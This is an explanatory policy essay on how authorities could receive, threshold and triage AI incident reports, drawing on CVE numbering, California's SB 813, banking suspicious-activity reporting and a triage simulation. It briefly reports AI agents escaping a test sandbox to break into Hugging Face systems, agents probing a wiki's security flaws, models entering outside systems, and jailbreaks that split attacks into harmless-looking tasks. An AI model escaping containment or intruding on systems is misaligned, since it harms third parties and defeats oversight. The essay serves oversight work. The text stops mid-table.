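Software security has delegated part of its work on a much larger scale. A publicly known software flaw can receive a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, so that people writing about it know they mean the same flaw. MITRE runs the programme with US government money but leaves most of the numbering to several hundred other organisations, including software companies, national cybersecurity agencies and research groups. Each has a defined scope. Microsoft, for example, numbers flaws in its own products.

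The organisation whose scope covers the product decides whether a flaw gets a number. Higher-level bodies recruit and supervise these organisations, and an assigner of last resort handles products outside every organisation's scope. If a researcher insists that something is a flaw and the software's maker denies it, the researcher can appeal to a higher-level body. The programme can also mark a published record as disputed so that users can judge for themselves.

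The programme published about 40,000 records in 2024. However, delegation adds capacity only to the delegated step. A central team at the US National Vulnerability Database analyses the numbered flaws, and it has built up a large backlog. The programme also still depends on its centre, and in April 2025 its federal funding came within about a day of running out.

It might be useful to delegate the numbering of AI incidents. If OpenAI had assigned a number to the incident in which the German wiki was overrun, the researchers, the site's owner and any whistleblower could all have used it in their reports, and the AI Office would have had less trouble matching them. It would be a mistake to also let OpenAI decide how serious the incident was.

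California is experimenting with delegating the assessment of AI systems themselves. SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, creates "independent verification organizations", outside bodies that the state recognises as able to assess an AI system's risks. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for recognising these bodies and procedures for suspending them. Grounds for suspension include misleading statements in audit reports, conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) adds that Newsom has told state agencies to speed up the work.

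A verification organisation under this law has no power to clear or block a model. The law doesn't require developers to hire one, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the framework voluntary. The state checks the organisation rather than its individual judgements. Each organisation must report every year on its methods, its funding and any changes to its application, but the report need not include its findings on particular models.

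There is also no rule for resolving disagreements. If one organisation judged a model safe and another dangerous, both assessments could stand, and the developer could show customers the one it preferred. If the model later harmed someone, a court could treat an audit that met the agency's standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

The original bill would have given outsiders much more power. Under the drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Attorney General would have recognised private organisations for renewable three-year terms, and those organisations could have certified models and withdrawn certificates. In a lawsuit over injury or damage, a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. That would have given developers a reason to hire a reviewer, but also a strong reason to choose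 a lenient one. Legislators later proposed a state commission instead, then dropped that too.

### What carries over to AI

Wei and Heim conclude that it is hard to use one reporting system both to learn from mistakes and to hold someone responsible for them, a lesson that applies to all four ways of dividing the work. A pilot won't volunteer a mistake to the body that would issue the fine for it. Very few systems in the nine industries they studied combine the two aims, and they suggest that a government that wants both may have to build separate systems. This is a better argument for dividing review than the need for capacity, because a larger budget wouldn't solve the problem.

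For AI, one body could receive voluntary reports from engineers and learn from them, while another receives the compulsory reports and can punish. An engineer who noticed in May that agents were leaving messages on a German wiki might have told the first body well before the company was ready to tell the second. The US National Transportation Safety Board has no regulatory powers but still gets companies to cooperate. It allows outside parties to take part in its investigations, and Wei and Heim report that these parties are more willing to take part because they gain access to information about the incident.

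Dividing reports by severity also looks transferable to AI. In other industries, national and international systems focus on incidents that are severe, point to greater risks, or hold lessons for the whole industry, and local or specialist bodies handle the rest. The AI Office could review reports of agents escaping from a laboratory, for example, and leave a faulty chatbot at a single bank to the financial regulator. Someone would still have to check whether the same fault was appearing at many banks.

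Wei and Heim are much less sure about copying ASRS as a whole. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share details of their models and training data. Labour unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, but the AI industry has almost no unions. The FAA also works closely with airlines, and a regulator that worked as closely with AI companies might end up serving their interests. Aviation reports cover a single industry, while a fault in one language model can cause trouble in a school, a bank and a hospital on the same day.

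These lessons come from comparison rather than a trial. Wei and Heim did not weigh the costs of incident reporting against its benefits, and all nine of their case studies centre on the United States. They also left out security incidents, in which someone attacks the AI system itself. The European medicines procedure was not among their cases, so there is even less evidence for using it on capability findings.

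### Gaps and uneven standards

Critics of divided review can point to American cybersecurity. Wei and Heim cite a count of 22 federal agencies with at least 45 reporting requirements between them, some of which duplicate others. A company under attack may have to report the same event several times, and an analyst who wants a full account has to gather it from several agencies. Having many agencies also doesn't guarantee that one of them is responsible for every case, and there is still no federal agency responsible for models that escape control.

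Supporters can reply that a divided system needs a shared intake point and a reviewer of last resort, and that neither requires a central team to judge the cases. Wei and Heim describe how the US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of chemical spills, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and sends each one to the agencies concerned. The CVE programme's assigner of last resort is an example of the second role. This reply largely answers the complaint about gaps, but supporters who make it also concede part of the case for a central office, since someone has to run the intake point and notice the reports that nobody else wants.

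Uneven standards are harder to deal with. From January 2027, New York will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, while California normally allows 15 days. Differences in how reviewers judge a case would matter more, because a company could look for the most lenient reviewer. Under SB 813, each verification organisation proposes its own benchmarks and methods when it applies for recognition. The agency can turn down weak methods, but two recognised organisations could still test the same model in ways that aren't comparable.

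An expert panel that Newsom convened in the autumn has proposed that the state set baseline standards for all the major developers. Licensed verification organisations would turn those standards into tests and give state regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Regulators could then compare different organisations' findings about the same model, which SB 813 gives them no regular way to do. The panel's 85-page report, which Newsom presented on 18 November 2026, is meant to produce accurate risk assessments instead of regulatory theatre, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). Its recommendations will not be binding until the legislature acts on them.

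### Reviewers who depend on the companies they review

The most serious objection concerns money and access, because a laboratory that chooses its own reviewer can choose someone else next time. At a California Senate hearing in October 2026, Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, said that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs". Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes him as explaining that auditors want the laboratories to keep working with them. This is one person's testimony, and it doesn't show that METR ever softened a finding. But he had little to gain by admitting the pressure, and it can exist without anyone making a threat.

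The following month, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators it had chosen: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they will get internal access that may include source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the researchers responsible, depending on the task. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. Goodfire will publish its findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Few outside reviewers have had access like this.

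California already has some rules against conflicts of interest. SB 813 lets a verification organisation charge market rates to the company it assesses, but forbids payment that depends on the result. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors. According to CalMatters, an auditor may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, or retaliate against staff who blow the whistle, and the state can remove those who break the rules from the registry. These rules address bribes and job offers but do little about the soft pressure that Saurous described, because an auditor who obeys them all still wants to be hired again.

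Newsom's panel goes further and recommends that California "consider" having state officials, rather than developers, choose the auditor for each evaluation. This would remove most of the reward for being agreeable, since an auditor would not lose its next assignment by writing a harsh report. The European medicines procedure suggests that this arrangement can work even when companies pay. Companies in California would apparently still pay, since the panel also wants a surcharge on the fees they pay auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators.

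Having the state assign evaluators also has problems. There may be few qualified evaluators to assign. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California and dozens of countries want compulsory audits, and they would all be looking for the same few experts. The officials who assign the work can also have favourites. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI. A government that shared the critics' suspicion could exclude those evaluators, however good their work.

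More than 80 scientists in New York will contribute to a testing programme at Binghamton University, with computing power from a public-private partnership. The state has chosen not to use hired evaluators, and no AI company picks the scientists. But Engadget points out that they can study only what the companies disclose publicly, so they can't test an unreleased model. OpenAI's chosen evaluators may see such a model, and California's assigned evaluators would too if the legislature also gave them a right of access.

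## The dispute over how much should be reported

The amount of review work depends on the reporting threshold, the test that decides what a company must report. A high threshold covers only serious harm, so a small team can investigate every case. A low threshold also covers near misses and minor faults. Some of these may be the only warning before a disaster, but reviewers have to read every report to find them.

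### Why banks cry wolf

Most of the theory behind a high reporting threshold comes from banking. American banks must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) when they suspect a transaction is money laundering. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models what happens when the government fines banks for missing a launderer but not for reporting an innocent customer.

The model follows a single money transfer. The bank can pay to monitor the transfer, which gives it a clue, usually correct, about whether the transfer is laundering. The bank then decides whether to file a report. The government sees only whether the bank filed, not the clue, because a short form can't convey everything a branch knows about its customer. It then decides how hard to investigate. If the government proves laundering and the bank had filed nothing, the bank pays a fine.

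Now take a transfer that looks innocent. There is still a small probability, β, that it is laundering. Call the government's chance of uncovering the truth about an unreported transfer I, and the fine F. Staying silent then costs the bank β × I × F on average, while filing a report costs c, mostly in staff time. The bank files if

β × I × F > c

so a large enough fine makes it report even transfers that it believes to be innocent.

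An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 transfers are laundering and that the bank's clue is right nine times in ten. A bank that reports only the suspicious-looking transfers files 1,080 reports, and 90 of them, or one in twelve, concern real laundering. If monitoring costs $20 per transfer, a report costs $50 and the government would uncover 1 percent of unreported launderers, the bank will report selectively for any fine between about $280,000 and $4.5 million. With a tiny fine it wouldn't monitor at all. With a fine above $4.5 million it reports all 10,000 transfers, and the government learns nothing from a report because laundering is no more common among reported transfers than among transfers overall. Under the model's assumptions about how hard the government investigates, it would catch 67 of the 100 launderers when the bank reports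 selectively but only nine when the bank reports everything, the same number as if the bank never filed a report.

Takáts suggests charging banks a fee for each report, since every unnecessary one makes the others less useful. He also argues that as laundering becomes more harmful, fines for failing to report it should fall. The government would investigate more harmful laundering harder anyway, so keeping the old fine would push banks into reporting everything. A legislature that raises fines after a disaster, as he thinks the United States did after the attacks of 11 September 2001, could therefore end up with worse information.

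AI companies face similar incentives. A developer that hides a serious incident risks a penalty, while one that reports a trivial incident apparently risks little more than follow-up questions. The European Commission's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing makes filing even less risky, which corresponds to a lower c in the model. That should encourage honest reports, but in the model it also means that a smaller fine is enough to cause a flood of reports.

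The assumption that a report can't show how strong the suspicion is fits AI less well. Banks' forms are too short to show this, but an AI company can attach logs and test results. If a reviewer can quickly tell a strong report from a weak one, extra reports will waste time but won't make the important ones impossible to find.

### What became of the banks' reports

American figures from the period fit the model. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that receives the reports, raised its fines for missed reports from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The annual number of bank reports grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Yet prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. FinCEN complained of "defensive filing", in which banks reported transactions to protect themselves,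 whether or not the transactions looked suspicious. But prosecutors may have had other reasons to bring fewer cases, and Takáts claims only that the evidence is consistent with his model.

Banks and other businesses filed more than 4.1 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in 2025, about 8 percent more than in 2024, according to Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026). Criminal investigators at the US tax agency, the IRS, download thousands of SARs a month in the larger districts. "If everything is important, then nothing is important," one of their managers says in Mondaq's *SAR Quality Over Quantity*.

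The Cato Institute (2026), a think tank critical of the system, points out that only 11.7 percent of IRS investigations began with a suspicious activity report (SAR). But ABA Banking Journal's *Bank Secrecy Act filings used in most IRS-CI financial crime investigations* (2026) reports that investigators searched the banks' filings in 94 percent of their cases, and that in nearly 80 percent the main suspect had a link to a SAR. Both can be true if the reports seldom start a case but often help to build one. Likewise, a near-miss report might be of little use to an AI authority when it arrives but very useful a year later, when a similar fault hurts someone and a reviewer searches the files. This weakens the case for a high reporting threshold, which rests on the assumption that a report is wasted unless somebody investigates it.

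A threshold can also become too low because nobody updates it. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, a figure set in 1972. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, calculated that the equivalent in 2023 was about $72,880, and that adjusting for inflation would have cut the number of reports by at least 90 percent in each year since 2014. Law enforcement agencies opened only about 5.4 percent of the cash transaction reports filed with FinCEN from 2014 to 2023, according to Reg Report's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024). California's law could develop the same problem, because it applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and more companies will be able to afford that as computing gets cheaper.

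Research on Italian banks gives a more mixed picture of how enforcement affects reporting. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, compared banks that the authorities inspected in 2012 and 2013 with uninspected banks. Inspected banks then filed more reports, mainly if the authorities had followed up with a reprimand or another measure. The increase included high-quality reports, which the crying-wolf theory would not predict. dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, studied 2009 to 2012, after Italy had begun asking banks to use their own judgement instead of fixed criteria. They concluded that false alarms had probably increased and that banks had missed fewer launderers. However, they inferred the fall in missed cases from a theoretical model, because undetected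 launderers can't be counted directly.

These results are compatible, since pressure can produce both more good reports and more useless ones. How the authority applies the pressure also seems to matter. Gara and colleagues describe a comparison of two countries that had moved to the same kind of judgement-based reporting. Reports became more informative in the Netherlands, where supervisors concentrated on educating banks, but only more numerous in the United States, where supervisors relied on harsh penalties.

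### Early warnings and the Hugging Face attack

Supporters of broad reporting point out that the same failure can be harmless one week and disastrous the next. The agents that overran a German wiki were active until 2 July 2026, and some of them tried to exploit the site's security flaws. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test in an isolated environment got onto the internet and broke into part of Hugging Face's live systems. An authority that had heard about the wiki in May could have asked OpenAI what else its agents could reach. That might not have prevented the attack, and OpenAI may not have known enough in May to report anything. But a threshold that requires serious harm would have excluded the wiki incident, so the authority would not have had the chance to ask.

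Companies also have to look for such events before they can report them. The attack apparently led Anthropic to check more than 140,000 of its own test runs, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. Anthropic found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. A duty to report near misses would give companies a reason to run such checks regularly, but it could also lead cautious lawyers to advise against them.

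It is unclear whether the Hugging Face attack was reportable under EU law. Nobody died, and it would be a stretch to say that the attack irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. It could still qualify as serious harm to property, if breaking into a computer system counts, or as a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, if the agents exposed personal data, but neither is obvious. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that many terms in the law's definition of a reportable incident are vague or undefined. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argues that this attack was reportable but that future ones may not be.

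It is also unclear whether the AI Act applied at all. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx reports that experts therefore think the Act doesn't cover these incidents, while a Commission official has argued that it can apply when a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. If the experts are right, a developer would have no duty to report some of the most worrying behaviour of its newest models, because it happens before release.

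In practice, the Commission found out from the companies. Officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed them before going public. The AI Office later judged that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent formal questions, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post relaying Euronews reporting.

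Such a vague threshold can lead to both over-reporting and under-reporting. Hennis (2026) argues in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* that the wiki case was not a serious incident under the Act, yet OpenAI sent the Commission an incident report about it. In September, however, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on the "RubyGems" security incident, which the AI Office already knew about. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the Act isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before it must be reported.

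California's SB 53 is clearer, and it didn't require OpenAI to report the attack. Since nobody was hurt and the victim was a third party, the law would have covered the attack only if it had been a catastrophe. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* defines a catastrophe as an event involving at least 50 deaths, a chemical or biological weapon, or theft or damage costing over $1 billion, and the intrusion fell far short of that.

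The aims behind both laws seem to better support a lower threshold, because an authority that hears only about completed harm will be warned late. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reporting partly as an early warning system that should help authorities spot harmful patterns. The California Legislature wrote in *California SB 53* (2025) that it wanted the government to learn promptly of "ongoing and emerging risks".

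California may change its reporting threshold. In September 2026, Governor Newsom asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including the recent hackings. The recommendations he released on 18 November propose wider incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They would also cut the normal deadline from 15 days to 48 hours.

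The two changes would reinforce each other. A company can often establish within 15 days whether its agents escaped and what they did, but after 48 hours it may know only that something looks wrong. It will probably report anyway if staying silent is riskier. Reviewers would hear about real emergencies almost two weeks sooner, but they would also get more false alarms and less detailed reports. A short first notice followed by a fuller report would reduce the burden on companies, but reviewers would still have to read every notice.

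A state could use different thresholds for different purposes. It could investigate each serious incident and ask only for a brief record of each near miss, which staff would search when a pattern seemed to be forming. The problem Takáts's model describes would be much less serious in such a system, because serious reports would arrive separately and near misses could not bury them.

### Reading reports for trends

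The choice of reporting threshold matters less if reviewers don't have to judge each report separately. FinCEN (2026) already publishes analyses of trends across many banks' reports. For AI, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for tracking whether a particular kind of harm is getting worse.

The analyst starts with a precise question that names who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count, and over what period. The analyst then estimates the total harm and the exposure, meaning the number of opportunities for that harm to occur, in each of two periods. Comparing harm per exposure between the periods shows whether each use of the technology has become more dangerous. A raw count of incidents can't show this because it also rises with use and press attention. The trends in exposure and in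 harm per exposure determine which of four classes the problem belongs to.

| Class | Exposure | Harm per exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising or steady | Rising | Urgent investigation, possibly new rules |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling or steady | Keep monitoring in case safeguards fail |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising or steady | Protect the people still affected and find out why |
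| Receding | Falling or steady | Falling | Continue with current measures |

If the evidence can't support either trend, the analyst records the problem as "unclassifiable". Mengesha and colleagues treat this as a finding because it shows where data are missing.

They tried the method on conversations in which American users seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They counted a response as harmful if it encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. A language model searched the AI Incident Database and found two full matches for 2024, with one harmful conversation each. For 2025 it found 12 full matches, but estimated the number of harmful conversations at between 10,014 and 110,025.

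The range is so wide because an entry in the database can describe a single death or a problem that affects thousands of people. Six of the 12 entries described individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Three reported safety tests that had drawn harmful responses from chatbots, and the other three were composites summarizing a wider problem. The software gave each entry a minimum and a maximum number of conversations and added them up. Two of the composites account for nearly all the total. One was a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other was an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harms, including self-harm. Judging by the round numbers, these two appear to have contributed 10,000 to 110,000 conversations and the other ten entries only about 14 to 25.

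OpenAI's statement arguably shouldn't have been in the total. It gives the number of users at risk, which is closer to exposure, and doesn't show how often the chatbot responded badly. The software seems to have mixed up two quantities the framework is meant to keep apart. Matches in the OECD's monitor rose from eight to 77, but after Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and composites, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

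Mengesha and colleagues based their main estimate on usage data. OpenAI had said that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and had published how often its models respond well to difficult ones. The researchers applied these figures to all chatbots in the United States. They estimated that relevant conversations rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and harmful responses from 2.4 million to 4 million. The share of harmful responses therefore fell from 60 percent to about a third, which makes the trend "mitigating".

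That label could mislead someone who sees it without the numbers, since there were 1.6 million more harmful responses than the year before. It is also uncertain, because when Mengesha and colleagues allowed for errors in their estimates, the trend was mitigating in 58.6 percent of simulations, unclassifiable in 31.6 percent and escalating in 9.8 percent. The calculation assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT, which may be wrong for the role-playing chatbots popular with teenagers.

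The case also shows that some harms will never be reported, whatever the reporting threshold. The AI Incident Database had two full matches for a year in which perhaps 2.4 million conversations went badly. Few users will report a private conversation, and many may not realise that anything went wrong. An authority needs surveys or data from the companies to detect harm on this scale.

Trend monitoring is weaker against deliberate misuse. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers don't disclose how often they try and their failures mostly go unreported. The method also doesn't detect new ways of causing harm. The first escape from a test environment, for example, is a single event with no trend, so a reviewer has to read about it to recognise its importance.

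Collisions per mile can be calculated for self-driving cars in California because the state requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions and also has records of the miles driven. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these records with media reports in the AI Incident Database, which held only 75 incidents over 128 months, with an average reporting delay of 170 days. The paper concluded that statistical models alone can't determine the level of risk from such data, although a panel of experts could use them to judge which phase a problem has reached. Reading reports in aggregate therefore works best where companies must report minor events as well as serious ones, so it can make a low reporting threshold more manageable but is a poor substitute for one.

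### How to tell whether a threshold is wrong

A threshold is most clearly too low when the reports just above it never lead to action. If the number of these reports keeps growing while the number of cases that reviewers act on stays flat, the authority should consider raising the threshold. But reports may also go unused because the office has too few staff or a poor search tool. Reviewers could check by reading a random sample of the unopened reports. They should also wait a year or two before deciding that a report is useless, since American investigators often find old SARs useful.

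It is harder to show that a threshold is too high, because the evidence would be in reports that nobody sent. In banking, police investigations and criminals' confessions sometimes reveal transactions that a bank should have reported. The equivalent for AI is a serious case that the authority first hears about from journalists, researchers or victims. An investigation into a serious incident would provide stronger evidence if it found earlier near misses with the same cause that the company had no duty to report. If that happened repeatedly, the threshold would be too high.

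An authority could also test a lower reporting threshold before adopting it by having companies log minor events for a few months and reading a random sample of the logs. Anthropic's check found three break-ins among more than 140,000 test runs, or about one in 47,000, so a duty to report only confirmed break-ins of this kind would produce few reports. A duty to report every attempt could produce many more, but no comparable figure is available for attempts.

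All of this depends on the authority knowing how its reports were used. American Banker's *Justice Department must say what it does with SARs, GAO says* reports that FinCEN receives only limited data from law enforcement agencies on how they use banks' suspicious activity reports. The United States therefore has no good measure of which of the millions of reports it receives each year were worth filing. AI authorities are just starting to collect reports, and could record from the first one whether anyone acted on it.

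## Which reports are read first, and which stay unread

If an authority receives more reports than it can review, some will stay unread whatever the reporting threshold is. Which reports stay unread depends on the order in which staff read them.

### How a backlog grows

Suppose an office receives 42 reports a month and can review 21. After a year, 252 reports are waiting. If staff read in order of arrival, a report that arrives on the last day of that year will wait a year for review, and one that arrives on the last day of the second year will wait two years.

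Hiring more staff later would reduce the backlog only slowly. If the office could review 42 reports a month from the second year on, the backlog would stay the same size. At 50 a month, clearing it would take more than two and a half years.

Queues also form when there are enough staff, because reports arrive unevenly and some take much longer than others. In the standard model of a queue, with random arrivals and random review times, a reviewer who can finish ten reports a week and receives eight has an average of four on her desk. If she receives nine a week, the average rises to nine, and at nine and a half it rises to 19. An office that tries to keep its reviewers busy all the time will therefore have a backlog.

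In *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (2025), Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca expect AI authorities to receive more reports than they can handle. They point to EU data protection law, where people have gained less from their new rights because authorities are overloaded. Using data up to October 2024, they projected the OECD monitor's monthly counts of AI incidents and hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) to 2030. By then, the monitor would count more than 2,500 a month in their worst case and about 1,000 in their average case. In their best case, strong regulation brings the number below its 2024 level.

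These scenarios depend heavily on what regulation is assumed to achieve. Cebrian and colleagues use jailbreak prompts, which trick a chatbot into ignoring its safeguards, as evidence that an intervention can work. The prompts became less common after OpenAI made ChatGPT harder to trick in June 2023. But OpenAI was repairing its own product, which is easier than getting a whole industry to change.

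The monitor's method has also changed since the projections were made. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models have classified the news events since November 2024, and the OECD is applying the same method to older entries. The peak of 844 a month in early 2024 comes from the old method. AI News, citing Stanford's AI Index, gives a monthly peak of only 435, in January 2026. The monitor's total has since risen faster, from about 18,935 around 10 November 2026 to about 19,565 around 2 December, or nearly 30 a day. That rate is not far below the average scenario for 2030, though some of the additions may be older events.

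Many of these events would never reach a reviewer. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* lists Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts as a hazard, and job cuts at the airline Qantas as an incident. The projections are a reasonable argument for preparing for overload, but an authority can't use them to work out how many reviewers to hire.

### Merging duplicates before ranking

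A single fault can produce many reports. TIME cites an estimate that Grok, xAI's chatbot, was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour after an update let users alter pictures of real women and minors. If one image in a thousand led to a complaint, an authority would receive roughly 160 complaints a day about that update.

If staff ranked those complaints separately, many would get similar high scores and crowd the top of the list. Reviewers could then spend weeks confirming the same fault while a different case waited just below. Merging the complaints first avoids this and can also change their rank. One complaint might show that the tool is easy to misuse, and another that it accepts photographs of children. A reviewer who sees only one will underestimate the problem. The number of complaints is also useful evidence, so staff should keep all the duplicates and link them in one file.

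The OECD's monitor merges events automatically. Software turns the summary of each new event into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then finds the ten existing events with the most similar lists. A language model checks whether the new event belongs with any of them. If it doesn't, the monitor creates a new entry.

Grouping reports by event works best when they arrive close together. The OECD's monitor adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event. Four days may be enough for news coverage, which usually peaks early. An authority would need a much longer window, since a company's report may arrive on the fifteenth day and a whistleblower's message months later.

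When software matches reports, a person should confirm any match that would take a report out of the queue. A missed match wastes some of a reviewer's time, but wrongly merging two events can hide a new failure in a closed file, which is usually worse.

Matching by similarity works badly when several AI systems cause harm together. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 for assuming that each incident comes from one system on one occasion. It gives the example of German petrol stations, where pricing algorithms reacted to one another and prices rose although nobody had agreed to raise them.

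Suppose thirty drivers complain about thirty petrol stations, owned by different companies that use different pricing algorithms. Each complaint is about a few cents a litre, so each ranks near the bottom. A reviewer who checked the algorithms one at a time might find nothing wrong with any of them and close all thirty complaints. The harm comes from how the algorithms interact, so the reviewer has to group the complaints before ranking them.

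A single attack can also produce reports that look unrelated. Fernández Ashman and colleagues describe a cyberattack, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, in which state-linked hackers split the work into harmless-looking tasks so that Claude would carry them out. Reports about two of these tasks might share no wording. A reviewer would have to connect them through the account that gave the instructions, the organisations under attack or the dates.

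It would help if staff could search for all of these and put one report in several files. The pricing complaint at one petrol station might belong in both a file on that company's software and a file on the whole fuel market. Staff would then have to score the files, because a single complaint's score provides almost no information about the market. There appears to be no published test of how accurately anyone can do this with AI reports.

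### A simulation of four reading orders

After merging duplicates, staff still have to choose which reports to read. Cebrian and colleagues, two of whom work at the European Commission's research centre, built a computer simulation to compare four ways of choosing. The simulated reports come from ordinary users, organised crowdsourced efforts to find flaws, and experts.

Each report has a cost, which represents the time, expertise and computing power needed to review it. Its accessibility, a, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how easily someone could run into the risk or exploit it. Potential damage, d, is modest for most reports and enormous for a few. The averages in the table follow from the distributions in the paper.

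| Source | Reports per month | Average cost | Average accessibility | Damage scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 25 | 5.1 | 0.71 | 100 |
| Crowdsourcing | 12 | 8.8 | 0.50 | 200 |
| Experts | 5 | 25.7 | 0.29 | 500 |

Experts send only 12 percent of the reports, but those reports account for more than a third of the work. Reviewing all 42 reports would take about 360 units a month, and the reviewers have about 180.

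The simulation gives each report a priority score:

p = log(1 + a × d)

A flaw that is easy to exploit and could do a lot of damage gets a high score. A severe flaw that almost no one could exploit may get the same score as a minor one that everyone encounters.

Cebrian and colleagues ran the simulation 100 times for each policy. Under one policy, reviewers take reports in order of arrival. Under another, the control, they choose at random. The priority policy selects reports by score, and the diversity policy balances the score against coverage of different kinds of risk, such as privacy, security and bias.

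When reviewers processed reports in arrival order, the mean damage of the reports they processed was 181. It was 559 under the priority policy and 458 under the diversity policy, which covered more kinds of risk. The diversity policy's mean was 18 percent lower than the priority policy's, but still two and a half times as high as in arrival order.

The priority policy's advantage is smaller than the mean damage per report suggests, because severe reports take longer to review. Each processed report took an average of 11.18 units of review time under the priority policy and 8.60 in arrival order. With 180 units a month, reviewers would get through about 16 reports by priority and 21 in arrival order. Multiplying the number of reports by their mean damage gives the priority policy about 2.4 times the total for arrival order, compared with 3.1 times for the means alone.

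### When neglected sources report less

In the simulation, the priority policy favours experts because their reports tend to describe more damage. Ordinary users see that reviewers seldom process their reports, so they send fewer. Reviewers then hear even more about the risks that experts worry about and less about everyday problems. The incentive to report cannot fall below 0.5, so a neglected source sends fewer reports but never stops completely.

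If ordinary users sent half as many reports, the monthly total would fall from 42 to about 30. The experts' share would rise from 12 to 17 percent even though the experts had found nothing new, and an analyst might conclude that expert-type risks were growing. The monthly workload would also fall by about 63 units, so the backlog would grow more slowly, which a manager could easily mistake for success.

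The authority would lose information that experts can't easily supply. For example, a chatbot might give slightly worse medical advice in Polish than in English. Each user's complaint would describe little harm, and an expert who tested the chatbot in English wouldn't notice the problem. The priority score doesn't include the number of people affected, so these complaints would stay near the bottom no matter how many patients received the advice.

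Cebrian and colleagues built this reaction into the simulation, so the results can't show that real people behave this way. But it is plausible. Some railway companies left NASA's reporting scheme because they thought it was ineffective, and a user who never gets an answer has even less reason to keep reporting.

Reviewers' choices can distort the record. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counts 109 incidents added to the AI Incident Database between February and April 2026. At that pace, one editor's project can change the overall picture. The next three months' additions included a large group of reports from Kosovo, and the AI Incident Database warned readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs there. The clusters partly reflect which older reports the editors had got round to.

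### Highest score or highest total

The paper describes the priority policy in two ways that can lead to opposite choices. In the text, reviewers deal with the most significant risks first. In the equation, they choose the set of reports with the highest total score that fits within their capacity. Suppose they have 20 units of capacity left and five reports to choose from.

| Report | Cost | a × d | Priority score |
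|---|---|---|---|
| A (a = 0.2, d = 2,000) | 20 | 400 | 5.99 |
| B | 5 | 120 | 4.80 |
| C | 5 | 105 | 4.66 |
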